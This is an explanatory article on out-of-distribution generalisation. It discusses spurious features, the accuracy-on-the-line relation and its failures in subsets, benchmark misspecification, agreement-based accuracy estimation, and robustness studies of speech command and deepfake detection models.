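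Suppose a model that uses only the stable features has an error variance of 1, and the noise in the spurious feature has a variance of 0.5 on ID data and 4 on OOD data.

| Model | ID loss | OOD loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stable features only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spurious feature added, coefficients fitted on ID data | 0.33 | 1.89 |
| Spurious feature added, coefficients fitted on OOD data | 0.66 | 0.80 |

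Fitted on ID data, the model gives the spurious feature a weight of two thirds, which is too much once the feature becomes noisier on OOD data. The OOD loss exceeds 1 only if the OOD noise variance is above 2. If the feature were less noisy on OOD data, adding it would help on both distributions.

### Tuning regularisation on ID data

Ordinary tuning can increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analysed linear regression with a ridge penalty in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their setup, the target depends only on core features, but spurious features are correlated with them, as a blue background is with boats. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they replaced an example's core features with those of an unrelated example and calculated the covariance, C, between the model's output and the original target.

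Without a penalty, C is zero on average. As the penalty grows from zero, ID loss at first falls and C rises. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty with the lowest ID loss lies in the range where C is still rising, provided there are enough training examples per feature and the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A developer who increases the penalty from zero to minimise ID loss therefore also makes the model rely more on the spurious features.

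They connect C to OOD performance through a lower bound. When core and spurious features are independent in the test data, and the outputs and targets have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared-error loss is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). The bound is 0.09 for C = 0.3 and 0.40 for C = 0.6. A rising lower bound does not prove that the loss rises, but they report numerical results that support the claim that it does.

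Label noise matters in this model too, but not through memorisation. The result assumes more training examples than features, so the model cannot fit the noise exactly. Without random noise in the targets, however, regression with no penalty would recover the true weights exactly, so a penalty could not improve ID loss. Noisy labels can therefore favour spurious features just by making regularisation worthwhile. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, a stronger penalty raised both ID and OOD accuracy, because the features it suppressed did not help on ID data.

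### Accuracy on the curve

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can also bend. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied shifts that change only the proportions of two subgroups. In a typical case, the majority subgroup makes up 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data, so

ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

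They trained 500 models on each of six image datasets, varying the architecture, learning rate, batch size and training length. When they plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the models lay close to a curve that they compare to a crescent moon. On datasets with a spurious correlation, including Waterbirds, part of the curve sloped downwards, so models that were better on the majority were worse on the minority. Beyond a turning point, the two accuracies rose together.

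Overall OOD accuracy can rise even when the slope in this plot is downward. According to the two formulas, ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy falls when minority accuracy drops by between one and nine points for each point that majority accuracy gains. If majority accuracy rises from 90% to 94% and minority accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, ID accuracy rises from 88% to 90.6% and OOD accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. If minority accuracy fell by only two points, both would rise.

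To test whether the spurious correlation caused the bend, Liang and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that differed only in how strongly the label (air or land) correlated with the type of object (vehicle or animal). The number of images per label and per type was the same in every set. The stronger the correlation, the more the curve bent. The probit scale straightened the curves only for datasets without a spurious correlation.

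Their theoretical explanation is less convincing because it assumes that the image contains no information about the subgroup beyond what the label provides. In Waterbirds the subgroups are the backgrounds, which are visible in every image. The theory can therefore explain an accuracy gap caused by a model favouring one class, but not one caused by the model using the background.

Spurious correlations also undermine estimates of OOD accuracy based on agreement between models. Liang and colleagues found that these estimates were almost exactly right without a spurious correlation but too high with one. Models that rely on the same background tend to make the same mistakes, so they agree even when they are wrong.

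### Label noise is not a necessary condition

An inverse correlation arises when models differ in how much they rely on something that helps on ID data and hurts on OOD data. Memorising wrong labels can cause this, but the two-cue example has no wrong labels, and neither Teney and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues added any to their datasets. Both groups' datasets probably contain some natural label errors, so memorisation may have contributed. Its contribution on Camelyon17 is probably small, because the models along each falling trend differed only in a linear layer on frozen features.

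A spurious feature does not guarantee a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy either. Sanyal and colleagues found a positive one for networks trained on satellite images with correct labels, even though region predicted the label in training. Their networks differed in size, learning rate and weight decay. Teney and colleagues compared models across training epochs and ways of rebalancing the data, and these differences may have changed the models' reliance on the spurious feature more than their general skill.

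The remedy depends on the cause. With enough data, a model of fixed size can no longer memorise most of its wrong labels. But with more images from the same source, the background cue in the example would still be right 90% of the time, which is why Teney and colleagues argue that scale alone is unlikely to prevent inverse correlations. Correcting the labels would not help in this case either, because most waterbirds in the training images would still be on water.

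## Benchmarks where the overall line hides failing subsets

Models readily learn spurious features, yet on most benchmarks OOD accuracy still rises with ID accuracy. Two recent papers, both led by Olawale Salaudeen, explain this differently. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* argues that averaging over a mixed OOD test set hides groups of examples on which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many test sets contain no shift that would make a spurious feature harmful.

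The two-cue example from the tumour slides section shows how averaging can hide a failure. Models follow a background cue on a share of the images and, on the rest, a stable cue that is right 75% of the time. Suppose the background cue is right for 90% of ID images and 80% of OOD images.

| Share of images on which the model follows the background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, all images | OOD accuracy where the background is right (80%) | OOD accuracy where it is wrong (20%) |
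|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |

Overall OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, but on a fifth of the OOD images it falls from 75% to zero.

### How OODSelect finds subsets

In real data, nobody knows in advance which images have backgrounds that will mislead the models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to find groups of such images using only the models' answers. They trained many models on the ID data and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. OODSelect then looks for a subset of those examples, of a chosen size S, on which OOD accuracy correlates least with ID accuracy across the models, with both accuracies on the probit scale.

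There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives every OOD example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and minimises

correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

where the second term is a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower this sum, until most of them are near 0 or 1. The method may miss the best subset, and a dataset may have no subset with a negative correlation.

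Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, using more than 35 image architectures and a range of language models. They used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose settings and 20% to measure the correlations. For each OOD set, the table gives the largest subset whose linear correlation is −0.3 or lower. Unlike R², linear correlation shows direction, ranging from −1 when the points lie exactly on a falling line to 1 when they lie exactly on a rising one. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

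| OOD data | Subset size | Linear correlation, full set → subset | Rank correlation, full set → subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 → −0.46 | 0.84 → −0.32 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 → −0.96 | 0.90 → −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 → −0.62 | 0.48 → 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 800 (30%) | 0.95 → −0.33 | 0.61 → −0.43 |
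| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 → −0.54 | 0.81 → −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, animals at a new camera site | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 → −0.40 | 0.60 → −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 250 (6%) | 0.81 → −0.30 | 0.67 → 0.35 |

Smaller subsets often gave much stronger correlations, such as −0.99 for 30,000 X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive on the PACS and hospital 5 subsets. A few outlying models may be causing the negative linear correlation there.

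### What the subsets contain

At the Terra Incognita camera site, OODSelect tended to leave out daylight photographs with a bobcat in the centre, which resemble the training images. It selected partly hidden bobcats and night-time infrared photographs. This fits the idea that the better models rely on daylight scenes.

The X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. About 39% of the selected X-rays were normal, compared with 38% of the full OOD set, so a change in class frequencies does not explain the reversal. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in patients' sex and race, in the presence of support devices, and in the frequency of "Pleural Other" (disorders of the lining of the lungs), which rose from 61% to 68%. Those percentages are too high to be shares of all patients, because almost everyone with an abnormality would need to have a disorder in this category.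 Salaudeen and colleagues may have counted only X-rays whose reports mention the condition. They also found that models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

Most of the other datasets have no such information about each example. Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common. The answers included "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", but they were inconsistent, and the researchers did not rely on them.

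### Selection effects and wrong labels

A search over thousands of examples could find a negative correlation by chance. Testing the selected subset on held-out models is a good safeguard, because a subset that only fits peculiarities of one group of models should not reverse the trend for another. The X-ray correlation stayed negative, though weaker, even when the selection and test models came from different architecture families. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, so taking fewer examples is not enough to reverse it. Selecting the images least like the training data did not reveal the negative correlations either.

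Salaudeen and colleagues also tested the examples that models misclassified most often. Correlations on these were usually near zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect does not simply pick difficult or mislabelled examples. The evidence is weaker for mislabelled examples, because they are a different group from the ones that nearly every model gets wrong. In a two-class task, a correct answer counts as an error when the test label is wrong, so more accurate models score lower on mislabelled examples. OODSelect would tend to select these examples, and the falling trend would carry over to held-out models. The three largest subsets in the table all come from two-class tasks, so it would be worth having experts check a sample of their labels.

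The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem. Adding examples that every model gets right makes a subset larger without changing the direction of the trend. An invented OOD set of 1,000 examples shows the effect, with models A, B and C in order of increasing ID accuracy:

| Examples | Number | A correct | B correct | C correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model is right | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |
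| Better models do better | 200 | 100 | 130 | 160 |
| Better models do worse | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Whole set | 1,000 | 86.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Whole set without the second group | 800 | 95.0% | 93.8% | 92.5% |

Accuracy falls from A to C on a subset containing 80% of the examples, although the better models do worse on only 10% of them. The correlation does not depend on how steeply accuracy falls, so the 77% figure for X-rays does not mean that better models fail on 77% of patients.

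Jarvis's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The model with the lowest overall accuracy on a subset can still get most of that subset right. A correlation of −0.46 also leaves room for the best ID model to do well on the subset.

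Finding a subset with a negative correlation doesn't show that the distribution shift caused that correlation. In the two-cue example, the background also misleads on 10% of ID images, and models that rely on it fail there too. Running OODSelect on ID test data would be a useful control, but none of the reported baselines does this. The experiments do show that a strong overall line can coexist with large subsets where the trend reverses. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that the overall correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, where the preprint had "is often".

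### Shifts too mild to punish a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues ask why ordinary training, which uses whatever features predict the label, often achieves the highest OOD accuracy on benchmarks meant to test methods for avoiding spurious features. They call such benchmarks misspecified, because a benchmark can test for reliance on spurious features only if a model restricted to stable features would do better on its OOD data than a model that uses all features.

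A small Gaussian example shows how much weaker the spurious correlation has to become, if it does not reverse, to meet Salaudeen's condition. Suppose a stable and a spurious feature, independent within each class, both average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with variance 1. The best classifier for the training data weights them equally. In the OOD data, the stable feature is unchanged, while the spurious one averages +r and −r and has variance v. The OOD probit values are then

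both features: (1 + r) / √(1 + v)

stable feature only: 1

so the spurious feature is harmful exactly when 1 + r < √(1 + v). If the variance is unchanged, r has to fall below 0.41. If the averages are unchanged, the variance has to more than triple.

| Spurious feature in the OOD data | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy with the stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.1% | 84.1% |
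| Averages 70% as large | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| No relation to the label | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Relation reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Same averages, variance of 8 | 74.8% | 84.1% |

In the second row, the shift lowers the accuracy of a model that uses both features, but the model still beats one that ignores the spurious feature. A benchmark with this shift would therefore reward reliance on the spurious feature. Increasing the weight on that feature, up to equal weighting, always raises ID accuracy. It also raises OOD accuracy over most of that range when the relation weakens to 70%, but lowers OOD accuracy over the whole range when the relation reverses.

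Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues classify a dataset as misspecified if it still shows the line, because the line disappears when their conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited fail this test. The audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used benchmark suites, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). All seven full OOD sets in the OODSelect study would also fail, since their linear correlations range from 0.80 to 0.99. Versions of Colored MNIST that reverse the link between colour and label meet the conditions by design.

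Whether in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together on a dataset can depend on how researchers measure accuracy. On CivilComments, the two have a correlation of 0.98 in the OODSelect study, which uses average accuracy, but Teney and colleagues found a trade-off between them using worst-group accuracy.

The line is also an imperfect test of whether a benchmark contains a harmful shift. White noise weakens the line on CIFAR-10 without any spurious feature, so a missing line doesn't prove that a benchmark tests reliance on spurious features. The line can also persist under a shift that breaks a spurious correlation, as it did for the networks Sanyal and colleagues trained on correctly labeled satellite images.

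According to Stanford HAI's article, the paper recommends that researchers prefer benchmarks where in-distribution accuracy does not track out-of-distribution accuracy, avoid averaging results across datasets, and select models using tests that reflect the intended use. Salaudeen and colleagues also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious correlation without anyone planning it. To show why this matters, the article describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs. Many of the positive X-rays showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients.

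The choice of benchmark also matters for language models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined how well OOD datasets for question answering reveal models' reliance on known shortcuts, and found that the datasets differed greatly.

### Arguments for the overall average

One defense of the line is that deployed models also meet a mixture of cases. If the OOD test set has the same mixture as deployment, the model with the highest average accuracy will make the fewest errors. In the two-cue example, following the background raises OOD accuracy from 75% to 80%, and a company that cares only about total errors should accept that gain.

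This reply depends on the mixture staying the same. In the example, relying on the background helps if it misleads on fewer than 25% of images and hurts if it misleads on more, so a change from 20% to 30% would reverse the line's slope. The average also hides whom the errors affect, which matters if the failing subset consists of patients with a particular condition.

Defenders can also point out that non-causal features can be stable. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) give the example of predicting an illness from its symptoms, which do not cause the illness but do help predict it. They also re-examined results by Nastl and Hardt, who had found that models using all available features did better in new domains than models using only causal ones. In the data on income, public health coverage and voting, the relation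 to the target changed for many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, but hardly changed for many non-causal features.

Machlanski and colleagues then simulated both situations. A model using all features did better when the non-causal relations stayed the same, and a model using only the causal feature did better when those relations reversed. So ordinary training may do well on average because the shifts are mild, and a benchmark with mild shifts is a fair test for someone who expects similar ones.

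Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues respond that a harmful correlation can persist in both training and OOD data. If an occupation is mostly male in both, a model that uses gender to predict it may have good average accuracy and still do poorly on women in that occupation. This is a strong reason to examine subgroups, but it doesn't show how often spurious features lower overall OOD accuracy. Benchmarks chosen because they lack the line can't show that either, since the selection determines the answer.

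### Estimating OOD accuracy from agreement

Some methods use the line to estimate OOD accuracy without labels, and these can fail when ID and OOD accuracy don't follow a line. The best-known is agreement-on-the-line, which Baek, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2022. They measured how often two neural networks give the same answer. Where accuracy-on-the-line held, ID and OOD agreement also lay close to a line on the probit scale, with almost the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line.

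Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of ID examples and 79.5% of OOD examples, and another pair agrees on 96% and 88.5%. On probit axes, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.2. A network with 95% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, so its estimated OOD probit value is 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.2 = 1.116, or 86.8% accuracy. In practice, one would fit the line to many pairs.

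Baek and colleagues observed the matching lines only for neural networks and had no general proof that the lines must match. Liang and colleagues found that the estimates can also be too high when the networks share a spurious feature.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agreement and nine other methods of predicting OOD performance, using 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. It measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true OOD accuracies. A value near 1 means the method ranks the models correctly, and a negative value means it tends to rank worse models higher.

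The table compares agreement with two other methods. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold using labelled ID data, then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD examples above it. Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the model's predicted classes on OOD data with the class frequencies in ID data, and gives a lower accuracy estimate when they differ more.

| OOD test data | Agreement | ATC | COT |
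|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| PACS, new visual styles | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| FMoW, later satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.96 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.92 |
| CheXpert, women who are ill | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 |

The last three datasets have strong spurious correlations, and each OOD test consists of one subgroup on which models do badly. None of the ten methods exceeded 0.7 on CelebA, and only one did on each of the other two. A developer who used agreement to choose a chest X-ray model for the CheXpert subgroup would tend to pick a worse one.

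Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are overconfident. In CelebA, blond hair is strongly associated with women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. To check whether testing on a single class caused the failures, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on each PACS category separately. The correlations for agreement were still 0.68 to 0.92, which supports their view that spurious correlations are an important cause. But the comparison uses a different dataset, and each of the three subgroup results comes from only 30 models.

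COT's correlation of −0.96 probably has another cause. About 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, but all of the OOD test images do. A model that recognises 40% of the test waterbirds therefore predicts "waterbird" 17 points more often than the training frequency, and one that recognises 80% exceeds it by 57 points. COT gives the better model the worse score, whether or not the background misled either model. The PACS check did not include COT, so it isn't evidence against this explanation.

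Agreement can also fail without a deliberately chosen subgroup. Its rank correlation was −0.64 on Camelyon17, where ID accuracy is also an unreliable predictor. The correlation was 0.82 on CivilComments, so agreement does not always fail under natural shifts.

### A strong line from collapsed models

A high R² can also appear because some models' predictions no longer depend on their inputs. *Data Curation Matters* reports this problem in models that predict whether working adults in the United States earn more than $50,000 a year. The researchers converted each row of a census table into a sentence, and a language model turned the sentence into 4,096 numbers, called a text embedding. They trained classifiers on the embeddings and on the original table, using the same settings for both. Many classifiers trained on embeddings collapsed, predicting the same income class for everyone.

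A collapsed model's accuracy is the share of people in the class it predicts. If 60% of people in the ID data and 65% in the OOD data earn less than $50,000, every model that always predicts the lower class has 60% ID accuracy and 65% OOD accuracy. Suppose there are 50 such models and 50 working ones, whose ID accuracies vary evenly from 78% to 82% and whose OOD accuracies vary evenly from 72% to 76%, with no relation between the two. R² is zero among the working models but about 0.96 for all 100, because a line through two distant clusters fits well. That line would not help a developer choose among the working models.

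The study tested 4,615 model configurations, but only on this income task in five states and Puerto Rico, using scenarios chosen to illustrate the problem. It therefore doesn't show how often collapse creates a misleading line elsewhere. Developers can detect complete collapse without OOD labels by counting how often each model predicts each class. They can then recalculate R² without the collapsed models.

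## Spoken command recognition with noisy training audio

So far, the evidence for accuracy on the wrong line comes from simulated data and images. In July 2025, Anaïs Baranger and Lucas Maison tested the claim on speech in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*. They trained 40 models to recognise spoken commands, with and without noise in the training recordings. Accuracy on clean speech and accuracy on noisy speech rose together, and the relation was tighter after training on noisy audio. Unlike Sanyal and colleagues' experiment on images, theirs added noise to the sound and left the labels correct.

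### Forty models and one-second commands

Keyword spotting is recognising a word from a short fixed list, as a phone or smart speaker does when it waits for a command. The standard dataset is Google's Speech Commands, which contains 105,829 recordings of 35 everyday words, such as "yes" and "up", by 2,618 people. *Speech Commands* (2018), which introduced the dataset, explains that keyword spotters have to be small and use little energy, and that most of their input is silence or background noise.

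Baranger and Maison used one-second commands and five architectures:

| Architecture | How it processes a recording | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | Three layers of convolutions over time and frequency | 10 |
| DNN | Fully connected layers applied to short stretches of sound, then pooled over time | 10 |
| DNN-GRU | Fully connected layers, then recurrent layers that run through the recording in both directions | 10 |
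| TDNN | Five layers of convolutions over time | 5 |
| CNN14 | Six blocks of convolutions over time and frequency | 5 |

Within each architecture they varied layer width, in most cases from a quarter of the normal width to four times it. In three of the architectures, half of the models also had one fewer layer. All the models trained for up to 50 passes through the data with the same optimiser and learning rates, so the points on the scatter plots differ in architecture and size. Teney and colleagues found their falling trends on tumour slides by comparing the same network after different numbers of passes. Comparing finished models would not reveal that kind of trade-off.

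The models trained under five conditions: clean speech, masking (which hides parts of the input), environmental noise, impulsive noise (short bursts of sound), and environmental and impulsive noise together. The signal-to-noise ratio gives the strength of the noise in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

Baranger and Maison used signal-to-noise ratios from −5 to 25 dB. At 25 dB the speech has about 316 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. They tested the models with noise used in training, unseen noise, noise from a different source, and other speech datasets.

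### Clean and noisy accuracy rise together

The R² between clean and noisy accuracy was 0.71 among the models trained on clean speech and above 0.87 among those trained on noisy speech. The relation was therefore stronger after noisy training, whereas it would have been weaker if noisy training data had damaged it.

The R² of 0.71 is imprecise because it comes from only 40 models. If the models were an independent sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.84. The real uncertainty is larger because ten variants of one architecture resemble each other, but the data still rule out a negative slope.

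The clean-trained models are the better test of accuracy-on-the-line, because noisy speech was outside their training distribution. Their R² of 0.71 is well above the 0.44 that Miller and colleagues measured for white noise on CIFAR-10. This may be because everyday noise, like speech, tends to have most of its energy at low frequencies, whereas white noise spreads its energy evenly. On CIFAR-10, noise with the same covariance as the images also gave a much more linear relationship than white noise did. Baranger and Maison did not test this explanation.

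The noisy test set is close to in-distribution for the noise-trained models, because they trained on commands mixed with traffic noise at many volumes. Clean speech is hardly new to them either, since the noise is faint at 25 dB. Both axes of the plot then measure nearly the same skill, so one would expect a high R² even if the models would fail under a real change of conditions. The rise in R² from 0.71 to 0.87 may therefore reflect a smaller distribution shift more than a stronger relation between the two accuracies.

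### Other collections and HuBERT features

A different collection of speech is a harder test because the speakers, microphones and rooms all change. One of the collections was Common Voice, a large set of volunteer recordings. ID and OOD accuracy were less closely related on these collections than on noisy versions of the original commands. The relation also curved at low accuracy, much like the accuracy-on-the-curve that Liang and colleagues found between subgroups of images.

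The choice of axes alone can produce part of such a bend. Take a hypothetical line on the probit scale with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1. An increase in ID accuracy from 50% to 60% raises OOD accuracy by 7 points, from 16% to 23%, while an increase from 85% to 95% raises it by 23 points, from 51% to 74%. On ordinary axes, the line is shallower among weak models and steeper among strong ones, even though the same relation holds for all of them and OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy throughout.

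The models normally received mel features, which record how much energy a short stretch of sound has in each frequency band. In another experiment, Baranger and Maison instead gave them features from HuBERT, a large network already trained on unlabelled speech. With HuBERT features, all the models scored high, and the relation between ID and OOD accuracy almost disappeared.

This too is a weak argument against the line, because R² depends on how much the models' ID accuracies vary. Suppose OOD accuracy rises by one point for each point of ID accuracy, with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the models' ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, R² is 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86. If their standard deviation is only half a point, R² is 0.25/(0.25 + 4), or 0.06, even though the underlying relation is the same. But a developer whose candidate models all have nearly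 the same ID accuracy still can't use it to tell which will do best out of distribution.

### The metrics F and R

R² measures how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, but not whether noise training improved the models. Baranger and Maison used two other metrics for that. Fairness (F) is the overall accuracy gain over a baseline model, and is negative when accuracy falls. Robustness (R) measures how far ID and OOD accuracy have converged, using a ratio averaged over the models.

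Noise training lowered accuracy on Common Voice, as shown by an F of −0.06. R reached 30.41 on the same data, which could be mistaken for an enormous improvement.

A single model can produce a value like 30.41. Suppose, for illustration, that each model's ratio is its gap between ID and OOD accuracy before noise training, divided by the gap afterwards. All 40 models start with a gap of 20 points. Noise training leaves that gap unchanged for 39 of them, and the last happens to land almost exactly on the plot's diagonal, where ID and OOD accuracy are equal.

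| | Gap before | Gap after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 models, each | 20 points | 20 points | 1 |
| One model | 20 points | 0.017 points | about 1,177 |
| Average of the 40 ratios | | | about 30.4 |
| Average gap before, divided by average gap after | 20 points | 19.5 points | 1.03 |

A gap of 0.017 points is fewer than two recordings in 10,000, so a few more errors by that one model could greatly change the average ratio. Dividing one average gap by the other avoids this problem, as would taking the median ratio.

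Measures of convergence have another weakness, which different averaging would not fix, because a gap can close when ID accuracy falls as well as when OOD accuracy rises. A model that goes from 90% ID and 60% OOD accuracy to 50% on both has closed its gap but become worse on both tests. R therefore means little without F. On Common Voice, the negative F is more informative than the high R, which should not count as evidence that noise training helps with new speakers and microphones. Noise training did improve robustness in some of the other configurations.

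### Input noise is not label noise

The result seems to contradict Sanyal and colleagues, who found that noisy training data can reverse the line. But their trend on satellite images reversed only when three conditions held together, and the speech experiment met none of them:

| Condition | Satellite images with a falling trend | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Many wrong | Correct |
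| Fit to the training data | Exact, wrong labels included | Early stopping |
| Feature tied to the label | Region, in 90% of images | None added |

Whether the labels are correct matters most. A recording of "stop" with a dog barking over it is still labelled "stop", so a model can fit that label by learning to recognise the word despite the noise, without having to memorise the recording as it would if the label were wrong.

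Very strong noise is more like label noise. At −5 dB some commands may be inaudible, and a model could then match the label only by memorising the noise. These labels are still not misleading, because training on them never rewards a wrong answer to an audible word. If a developer mixes new noise into each recording at every pass, as is common, the model also has no fixed noise to memorise.

Early stopping would have made a reversal less likely even with wrong labels. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, networks began to memorise corrupted labels only after 10 to 12 passes through the data, when test accuracy had already peaked. They had memorised half of those labels after 18 to 23 passes. Those networks and data were different, but if memorisation took a similar number of passes here, 50 passes without early stopping would be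 enough for it to happen.

The noise also carried no information about the word. If traffic noise accompanies "left" as often as "right", a model can't use it to tell the words apart, so it doesn't learn a shortcut that becomes harmful when the noise changes. The theorem in *Accuracy on the wrong line* applies only to shifts that leave the signal features unchanged. Noise added to a recording obscures the sound of the word itself, so the theorem doesn't apply, however the models were trained.

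Baranger and Maison's study shows that accuracy-on-the-line can hold in speech despite input noise in both training and testing. It does not test the effect of label noise. A stronger test of the original claim would corrupt the labels and train the models until they fit the corrupted labels.

Maison has since returned to the subject in the last chapter of his thesis. According to Avignon University's *PhD defence 24/10/2025* (2025), the chapter uses keyword recognition models to show how ID and OOD performance are correlated, and examines how training data and preprocessing affect robustness. In November 2025, his page on the computer science bibliography dblp, *Lucas Maison*, listed the study with Baranger only as a preprint. Other work on keyword spotting has different aims. *PatchDSU* (2025), for example, proposes a training method that divides a recording's spectrogram (a picture of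 its frequencies over time) into patches and alters each one separately. Its tests use Speech Commands and two other speech collections, along with white noise and music, but they compare training methods rather than examine how ID and OOD accuracy relate across many models.

### Wrong labels on the same commands

Label noise and input noise have very different effects on Speech Commands, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *FedAudio*, found when they tested each separately. They used federated learning, in which each user's device trains on its own recordings and a server combines the results. The model was a small network of convolutional and recurrent layers. They repeated the tests on three other audio datasets:

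| Dataset | Task | Points lost with white noise at 10 dB | Points lost with half the labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | Recognise one of 35 words | 27.1 | 5.3 |
| Urban Sound | Recognise one of ten city sounds | 28.1 | 11.0 |
| CREMA-D | Recognise emotion in scripted speech | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| IEMOCAP | Recognise emotion in improvised speech | 6.0 | 19.4 |

Losses are measured in accuracy for Speech Commands and in F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, for the others. The comparison between white noise and label noise is not quite even, because white noise may also have made the test recordings harder, whereas the test labels must have been mostly correct. The model's accuracy on Speech Commands was 88.6% without added noise and still about 83% when half of the training labels were wrong, which would be impossible if half of the test labels were also wrong.

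The many wrong labels did little damage because Zhang and colleagues spread the errors for each word over roughly 20 of the other 34 words. Half of the recordings of "stop" kept the right label, while a typical wrong label appeared on only 2.5% of them. Because the right label was still about 20 times as common as a typical wrong one, the model could learn it. But with 30% of the labels wrong, the model needed four times as many rounds of training to reach 85% accuracy.

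Zhang and colleagues measured only ID accuracy, but their result is relevant to the wrong-line claim. A reversal requires label noise to harm OOD accuracy while leaving ID accuracy largely intact, and on Speech Commands ID accuracy fell little. If the wrong labels had also made the model less accurate in new conditions, a developer who checked only ID accuracy would have had little warning.

On IEMOCAP, which has only 2,943 recordings by ten actors, wrong labels lowered accuracy by three times as many points as white noise did, whereas in keyword spotting white noise did more harm. On CREMA-D, the other emotion dataset, the two lowered accuracy by about the same amount. A finding about noisy training audio in keyword spotting may therefore not carry over to another speech task, even for in-distribution accuracy.

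### Deepfake detectors

Synthetic speech detection is another test of the line under natural shifts, with labels that are mostly correct because researchers generate much of the fake speech themselves. Researchers in this field usually consider ID performance a poor guide to OOD performance, and *Echoes* (2026), which introduces a dataset of synthetic music, refers to a wider literature in which the two do not correlate. Detectors trained on three other music datasets did much worse on Echoes, with error rates of 31% to 42%. But the training data changes with each comparison, so these results don't show how ID and OOD performance are related across models trained on the same data.

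*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard for fake-speech detectors, is a better source. It tested 15 detectors on 14 datasets. Eleven of the detectors were trained on the same data, ASVspoof 2019. The score is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech, so lower is better. In-the-Wild is a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures from social media and video sites.

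| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 (ID) | In-the-Wild (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Nes2NetX | 0.12% | 7.75% |
| TCM | 0.18% | 7.79% |
| Wav2Vec2 AASIST | 0.22% | 11.19% |
| XLSR+SLS | 0.23% | 7.45% |
| XLSR Mamba | 0.42% | 6.70% |
| WavLM ECAPA | 0.76% | 34.64% |
| AASIST | 0.82% | 43.00% |
| HuBERT ECAPA | 1.05% | 38.65% |
| RawGatST | 1.06% | 52.53% |
| RawNet2 | 4.59% | 49.00% |
| Wav2Vec2 ECAPA | 29.69% | 30.69% |

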